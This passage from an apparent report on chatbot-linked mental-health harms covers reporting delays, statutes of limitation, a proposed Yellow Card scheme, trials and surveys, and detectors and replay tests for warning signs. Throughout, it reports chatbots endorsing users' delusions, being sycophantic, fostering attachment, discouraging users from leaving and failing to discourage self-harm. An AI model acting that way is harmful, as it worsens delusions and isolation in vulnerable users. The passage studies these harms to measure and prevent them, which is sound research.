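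Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If half of all cases passed each filter, only one in 64 would pass all six. In the imaginary man's case, nobody would attribute the harm to AI until his sister found the messages, and she might then prefer not to speak to a journalist.

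### The time limit for suing

Lawsuits can also make cases public, and they have deadlines too. In California, a person usually has two years to sue over a personal injury. Under the discovery rule, that period starts when the person discovers, or has reason to discover, the injury and its wrongful cause, so someone who recognises an injury three years later may still be able to sue. A company's reporting deadline depends instead on what the company knows.

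In Jolly v. Eli Lilly (1988), the California Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing starts to run once a person suspects, or should suspect, that someone's wrongdoing caused the injury. The plaintiff, whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, did not need to have the facts to prove it, because a person with a suspicion is expected to look for them.

If the imaginary man lived in California and the period for suing started at his hospital admission, he would have until 10 September 2030 to sue. If nobody had reason to suspect the chatbot before his sister found the messages, and he learned of them the same day, he would have until 20 November 2030. The developer could argue for an earlier date because the man always knew what the chatbot had told him and learned in hospital that he had been psychotic. His lawyers could answer that he still believed the chatbot. California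 also pauses the period for people who lacked the legal capacity to make decisions when their claim arose, but many people with a delusion can still sign a lease or keep a job, so they may not qualify.

After the press articles of 2025, a developer might argue that anyone who had become deluded while using a chatbot had reason to suspect the chatbot. A California appeal court rejected a similar argument in Nelson v. Indevus Pharmaceuticals (2006), refusing to assume that a woman who had taken a diet drug knew of its dangers merely because the news had covered them. Someone who has read such an article, as James in New York state did, is in a weaker position to answer the developer's argument.

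Other states are stricter. New York allows three years for most personal injuries and has no general discovery rule. It makes an exception for the hidden effects of exposure to a substance, but that exception was written for substances like asbestos and would be hard to apply to a conversation. Two people who have the same delusion and recognize it on the same date could therefore have different legal rights depending on where they live.

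### A Yellow Card for chatbots

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients, relatives and health professionals can report suspected side effects without having to prove that the medicine caused them. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose adapting the scheme to mental health harms from AI. They argue that clinicians see the patients but not how the model works, developers have the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators have legal powers but no information to act on.

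With such a scheme, the imaginary man's sister could have reported the case on the day she found the messages, without waiting for a developer to decide whether its chatbot was involved. In the EU, a regulator could also have compared her report with the developer's reports. If several families reported cases and the developer reported none, the regulator would have reason to ask how the company was looking for incidents.

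Many of the reports would be wrong. Some people will blame a chatbot for an illness that began before they used it, and a few will invent cases. Medicines regulators face the same problem and treat reports as a reason to investigate, not as proof. One common method compares the share of reports that mention a given problem across products. If 40 of 400 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, and 60 of 3,000 reports about its competitors do, the rates are 10% and 2%. Random mistakes should affect all the products similarly, so a fivefold difference is worth investigating, though the first chatbot could simply attract more people who are already ill.

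Publicity is harder to allow for because it can affect one product much more than others. A front-page story about a chatbot and delusions will bring in mistaken reports as well as true ones that people would not otherwise have filed. Au Yeung and colleagues also warn that people may interpret their experiences through a label, such as "AI psychosis", that they first encountered online or in a chatbot conversation. A reporting form could ask when the trouble started, when the person first suspected the chatbot and what prompted the suspicion. Analysts could then separate reports that followed a news story from the rest and check whether the pattern existed before the story.

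Privacy is a more serious objection to reporting harm from chatbots than from medicines. A report about a tablet can be a few lines long, but the best evidence about a chatbot is a transcript in which someone may have described their marriage, sex life and worst fears. The sister would also be reporting on an adult who might not agree that anything was wrong. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that secure conversation logs could work like an aircraft's flight recorder, but acknowledge that these raise significant privacy concerns.

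A sensible compromise would be a short form on which users report the product, the dates and the kind of harm. The regulator would collect a transcript only if it investigates and the user consents. The dates would often be enough to identify the model version. Without the transcript, the regulator would find it harder to reject false reports, but it does not need to verify each report to see that many people are describing the same kind of harm.

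Abraham and colleagues would rather extend the duties on companies. They suggest widening Article 73 to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest, and legal protection for companies that voluntarily report near misses. This would bring ordinary chatbots under the rule, but a 24-hour limit would not have helped the imaginary man during the eight months when nobody saw an incident. Mengesha and colleagues argue that some harms are too diffuse or private for individual reports to capture, and that measuring them takes surveys and data from the companies.

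A Yellow Card scheme could reveal an unexpected pattern, but it could not show how common a harm is. It would also rely on someone connecting the harm to the chatbot, and Italy's few reports of drug-related gambling suggest how much such a scheme can miss. Au Yeung and colleagues also want clinicians to ask about chatbot use, as they do about drugs, whenever they assess new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour, and to record the answers in a standard form. If clinicians did this for every such patient, whether or not anyone blamed a chatbot, researchers could find a case like the imaginary man's while he was still in hospital, ten weeks before his sister found the messages.

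## How long safety evidence takes to arrive after a model is released

A developer that reviews a chatbot three months after release will have heard about only part of the harm that has already begun. The size of that part depends on how long people take to report harm, which nobody has measured for chatbots.

### The share of harm reported so far

Suppose that harms begin at a steady rate over the time T between release and review, and that anyone who has not yet reported a harm has the same chance of reporting it each month. Statisticians call such delays exponential. The median delay, m, is the time by which half of people have reported. The reporting rate k is then ln 2 / m, or about 0.693/m.

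After s months, a fraction e^(−ks) of people have still not reported, where e is about 2.718. A harm that began s months before the review therefore has a chance of 1 − e^(−ks) of being in the count. Averaging this over every starting date in the period gives:

share reported = 1 − (1 − e^(−kT)) / (kT)

With a three-month review and a median delay of six months, k is 0.1155 and kT is 0.3466. By the end of the review, the developer has heard about 1 − 0.2929/0.3466, or about 15%, of the harms that began in those three months. The last column below shows how much longer the developer would have to wait to hear about 80% of them.

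| Median delay | Reported at three months | Further wait to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% | 1 month |
| 6 months | 15% | About a year |
| 2 years | 4% | About four and a half years |

These medians are illustrative. A median of one month might suit cases that develop as fast as Allan Brooks's did, while two years is shorter than the average time SafeLives clients had lived with abuse before they reached a service.

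In practice, some harms would come to light faster than others, so early reports would overrepresent the fast ones. If half of all harms had a median delay of one month and the other half two years, the developer would have received reports of 31% of them at three months, but 93% of those reports would concern the fast ones. It might conclude that its chatbot sometimes causes sudden crises and hardly ever causes slow withdrawal, even though both were equally common.

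Some people never report. If half never do, the three percentages fall to 29%, 8% and 2%, and the count never passes 50% however long the developer waits. The developer also can't tell from an early count how many of the missing reports are late and how many will never come. Fifteen reports from 100 harms could mean that the median delay is six months and everyone eventually reports, so 85 more reports will arrive. They could also mean that the median delay is one month and only about 26 people will ever report, so only 11 more will arrive.

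A successful model gains users after its release, so more of the harm will be recent than the steady rate implies, and the share reported will be lower.

### When a new model replaces the old one

Late reports may arrive after the developer has moved on to another model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. If a company reviewed a model seven weeks after release, then by the formula it would have received 40% of the eventual reports about harm from those weeks if the median delay were one month, 9% if it were six months, and 2% if it were two years.

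Replacement also makes it hard to tell which model a report is about. Suppose a company replaces model A with model B after three months. Each starts 100 harms a month, and the median delay is six months. Three months after the switch, the company has 167 reports, which it could file in two ways:

| Reports filed under | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use when the harm began | 121 | 46 |
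| The model in use when the report arrived | 46 | 121 |

The two models are equally harmful, but the first method makes the new one look about 60% less harmful than the old one, and the second makes it look more than two and a half times as harmful. The company would see that they are equal if it compared them at the same age, since each had 46 reports about its own harms after three months. But that comparison requires a start date for each harm, and gradual harms seldom have one. If someone's trouble built up from the month before the switch to the month after, they were using both models as it developed, so it is hard to assign the harm to either.

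Chat logs do not always show which model produced them. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a safety test from the conversations of people who had experienced delusional spirals, and the original model was unknown for 26% of the material they selected.

A model can also change without changing its name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 in October 2025 through an API, the connection that software uses to reach a model. They compared their results with another project's August test, which used the same 14 opening prompts and API address. In August, harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions, outnumbered protective ones, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. In October, protective behaviours outnumbered harmful ones by a similar margin. Different teams ran the two tests, so differences in method may explain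 some of the reversal. But a user who reported harm from "ChatGPT-5" that autumn could have been describing either version.

### Trials lasting weeks

Researchers can avoid waiting for reports by choosing a group of people and questioning all of them. In a trial published in 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that the trial had no group that gave up chatbots. The researchers could therefore compare ways of using ChatGPT, but could not measure the effect of using it at all.

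A later analysis, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), found that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. A user who was only following instructions might have no reason to look for such a change.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared friendlier and colder versions of one model, made by adjusting its internal activity to increase or reduce relationship-seeking behavior. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 89% completed the study. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later, and 87% of them finished.

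At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to four points. Over the same month, participants' sadness about their conversations ending rose by almost two points a week on average, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of that increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Four weeks of use brought no discernible psychological or social benefit. A developer that tested the relationship-seeking versions for only one session would have measured their appeal when it was highest and missed the growing attachment.

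*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and saw more of other people. This is surprising because they had mostly used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. But everyone in the study had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who depended on a chatbot, who are most at risk, would probably have refused.

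Other trials give different answers, partly because they tested different products:

- Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people in total, including a three-week trial in the United States. After three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, people were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world interactions.
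- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, followed 183 people for 21 days and found no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships.
- *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an app designed to improve students' wellbeing. Loneliness fell a little faster among students who had the app than among those who did not, although the effect was very small.
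- Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a longer study of severely lonely Chinese students. Loneliness fell more among those who talked to Replika, with measurements after one, three and five months.
- Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggested that chatbot conversations may leave people lonelier.

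Researchers rarely do longer follow-up. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a review of 33 studies, found only five that checked on people after the programme ended. One followed smokers for 52 weeks and still found a large benefit. In another, on eating problems, the benefit at 24 weeks was half what it had been at 12. Harms could also fade or persist, so a trial that stops on the last day of use can't show which of them last.

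### Panels lasting a year

Two recent studies followed people for about 12 months but did not assign anyone to use a chatbot. One of them, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and later resurveyed 439 of them. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship later, even if companionship had not been their main reason for starting. At the second survey, heavier users tended to spend less time with other people in person and to have lower wellbeing.

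However, the order of events is uncertain. Use at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. The link depends on use at the second survey, which measured use, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already unhappy or alone.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* used repeated surveys to test whether chatbot use predicts loneliness or loneliness predicts chatbot use. An increase in social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, as measured by one question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*,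 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys.

Losing more than half of the participants matters most if those in trouble are the ones who leave. In the Character.AI study, heavy users were less likely to return, and so were people with higher wellbeing. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for crises that nobody recorded. They had no access to Character.AI's update history, so they could not link changes in users to changes in the product. They began surveying in September 2024, finished in May 2026 and published in September 2026, two years after they began.

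### What these studies would miss

A four-week trial is too short to observe a harm that takes six months to develop, and most of the trials required very little use. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial had to use the chatbot for at least 2 hours 20 minutes over the month, whereas Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day.

The studies were also too small to detect rare harms reliably. The table gives the chance that each study would include at least one case if the harm affected one participant in 1,000 or one in 10,000 during the study. For the two panels, the calculation uses only participants who stayed to the end.

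| Study | People | Length | Chance of a case at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a case at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | 17% | 2% |
| OpenAI and MIT | 981 | 4 weeks | 63% | 9% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | 87% | 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 | 12 months | 36% | 4% |
| *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* | 979 | 12 months | 62% | 9% |

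A single case would be weak evidence of cause, since some people become psychotic without a chatbot. Suppose seven in 10,000 people would show signs of psychosis or mania during a trial anyway, and a chatbot doubled this to 14. Even if the French experiment had split its 12,000 participants equally, the expected numbers would have been about four cases in one group and eight in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level.

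The existing trials are reasonable evidence about common, modest effects such as loneliness, satisfaction with friends and attachment to a chatbot, but they provide almost no evidence about delusions. A trial can find "no significant effect" on average even if a few people are seriously harmed.

### Looking for warning signs

A developer could instead monitor its chatbot's behaviour from the first day. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft propose this in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) because a company cannot see from its data whether a user has been harmed. They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the others, it encourages the user to stay for its own sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence, or helps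 invade someone's privacy.

In their best detector, a classifier that needs little compute flags suspicious replies, and a language model then checks them. On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of its detections were correct and it found 76% of the instances, averaged across the eight behaviours.

The detector flagged 14.9% of 6,237 chatbot replies to people who had experienced delusional spirals, compared with 1.5% of about 10,000 replies in a general collection of conversations. The tenfold difference is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to the users alone because the two sets also came from different models. The 1.5% is also odd, because the two-step detector flags a reply only when the language model confirms it, so its rate should not exceed the 0.4% of general replies that the language model flagged on its own.

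Warning signs also came in clusters. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same. The behaviour may have grown within conversations, or a few conversations may have been full of it from the start. To tell these apart, researchers would have to look at how the rate changes over each conversation.

#### Replaying real conversations

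DelusionEval tests new models on old conversations. Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts from 18 users' chats, mostly about 20 messages long, and had each model write the next reply at many points. Another language model checked the replies for 16 behaviours. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in about 50% of its replies, and the later GPT-5.4 did so in 16%. But GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than both, did so in 32%, so a developer can't assume that the next model will be safer than the last.

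Longer conversation histories made several behaviours worse. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. A short test would therefore have understated the model's risk in long conversations.

Replaying old transcripts with a new model can't show how the user would have responded to the new model's reply, because the user's next message comes from the transcript. The test also omits chatbots' memory features. Researchers could build it only because 18 people had already been harmed and their logs had reached a university. They can use it to check quickly whether a new model repeats a known kind of harm, but a new kind would first have to be discovered through the same slow process.

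#### Testing what people actually use

Most automated tests use a model's API, but most users talk to the model through an app. To see whether this difference matters, Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. For the conversations in the app, research assistants copied every message between the two models by hand.

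ChatGPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. ChatGPT-5 showed more in the app, though the difference was smaller, so no single correction would make API results match what users experience. In the app, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the human graders agreed only moderately.

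#### Judging the whole conversation

The two models in the app suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. ChatGPT-4o suggested it most around the fourth turn and less as the simulated user got worse, while ChatGPT-5 suggested it more and more towards the end. Neither a total for the whole conversation nor a score for the last reply would show this difference.

Morrin and colleagues argue that testers should score every turn and report when a warning sign first appears, how long it lasts and whether the chatbot returns to a challenge it has dropped. They also want researchers to question the person after each conversation, which reading the transcript alone can't replace. Researchers would ask how certain the person now is of the idea, whether they would consider evidence against it and whether they feel an urge to continue. They could later ask how the person slept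 that night.

The subject of a conversation can also affect whether a chatbot suggests help to a distressed user. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,200 simulated conversations with six models, in which each delusional user was paired with one who was equally distressed but not delusional. The models recognised distress about equally well in both, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to suggest help when the user was delusional. With no special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns, while three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. A developer that tested only ordinary distress would have missed the problem, and asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not fix it.

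### Whether the signs predict harm

None of these tests followed real users to see who became ill. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish which patterns predict harm. This would mean recording those patterns, waiting for slow harms to develop and be recognised, and then comparing users who were harmed with similar users who were not. Much of this validation would take two years if the harms took two years to be recognised.

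Suppose researchers finish this work and find a sign that appears in the conversations of 80% of users who come to harm and 5% of those who do not. If 100 of a million users come to harm, the sign would flag 80 of them and about 50,000 others. A company that contacted everyone flagged would bother more than 600 people for each one it helped. The sign would be much more useful for comparing models, because if it appeared twice as often with one model as with another, the first would deserve investigation even if the company could not tell which users were harmed.

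A sign can also stop tracking harm when the model changes. If a developer trained its chatbot never to claim consciousness, its score on that sign would improve even if the chatbot still told users that their families were plotting against them. Morrin and colleagues warn that a fixed set of test prompts becomes less useful once developers train on it. The choice of sign matters too. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants' enjoyment fell while their attachment grew, so a company that measured only enjoyment would have thought the bond was weakening.

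Still, a developer doesn't need two years of evidence to stop a chatbot from begging a lonely user not to leave. The fix takes little effort, and few users would lose anything they need. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update, and even an unvalidated one could have helped. Early signs are good grounds for fixing a model but not for declaring one safe, because a low score may mean only that the test was designed for problems found in earlier models.

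### Following users up

Developers could get evidence sooner by checking on a schedule for harm that develops slowly. The cheapest step is to keep a dated record of every model version, system prompt and memory setting, including silent updates, and to keep old versions available for testing. Without these records, a report of harm that arrives two years late may be impossible to investigate. The records contain no user data, so keeping them doesn't threaten users' privacy. Companies worried about revealing trade secrets could deposit them with a regulator or an auditor.

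Next, a developer could ask a random sample of consenting users about their sleep, social contact and beliefs when they start using a new model, and again after three, six and 12 months. Users who stop using the model should stay in the sample, since its effects on them may be why they stopped. Dropout could be lower than in the Character.AI study, because a company can contact its own users directly. In that study, about 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment website, so the researchers could not contact them, but roughly nine in ten of the rest returned.

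The cost is modest for a large developer. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second. At those rates, the four surveys of the 68,000 people needed to detect a doubling of psychosis would cost about $2.1 million in participant payments, plus staff costs, if nine in ten people answered each follow-up. To compare two models fairly, the company would also have to assign users at random to one or the other for a few months and keep following both groups after everyone had moved to a newer model. It already assigns models at random for shorter periods in A/B tests.

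Surveys will miss users who are being harmed but think they are fine. Participants could therefore start the study, while they are still well, by naming a relative or friend whom the researchers may also question. In the Human Line accounts, relatives noticed isolation far more often than users mentioned it. But the named person could be a controlling partner who wants another way to monitor the participant, so the researchers should not share any information with that person. Participants should also be able to withdraw the name at any time, even though some will do so because they are becoming suspicious of their family.

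Access to conversations would add the most detail but also pose the greatest risk to privacy. OpenAI has shown that a company can analyse them on a large scale. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes how OpenAI researchers ran automated classifiers on about 3 million conversations by 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Outsiders have a harder time, as DelusionEval shows. Software removed names from its transcripts, and eight researchers then checked the excerpts by hand. They could not do this reliably for longer histories, so they did not release them, even though some of the worst behaviour appeared there.

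Akpinar and colleagues suggest analysing only the chatbot's replies, encrypting the results and deleting them when they are no longer needed. Replies often repeat what the user has said, so analysing them still exposes some private information, though less than analysing the whole conversation. A company that deletes everything after 90 days protects the privacy of millions of people who were never harmed, but it also destroys the evidence for anyone who recognises a year later that they were harmed.

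A reasonable compromise is to keep full conversations for long periods only for people who join a follow-up study. Approved researchers could analyse them in a secure system that prevents copying. Morrin and colleagues propose linking donated transcripts to hospital admissions and other health records under similar safeguards. For everyone else, the company could keep monthly totals of warning signs for each model version and delete the conversations on the normal schedule. Users could still export their own logs, as Brooks did, and decide later whether to share them.
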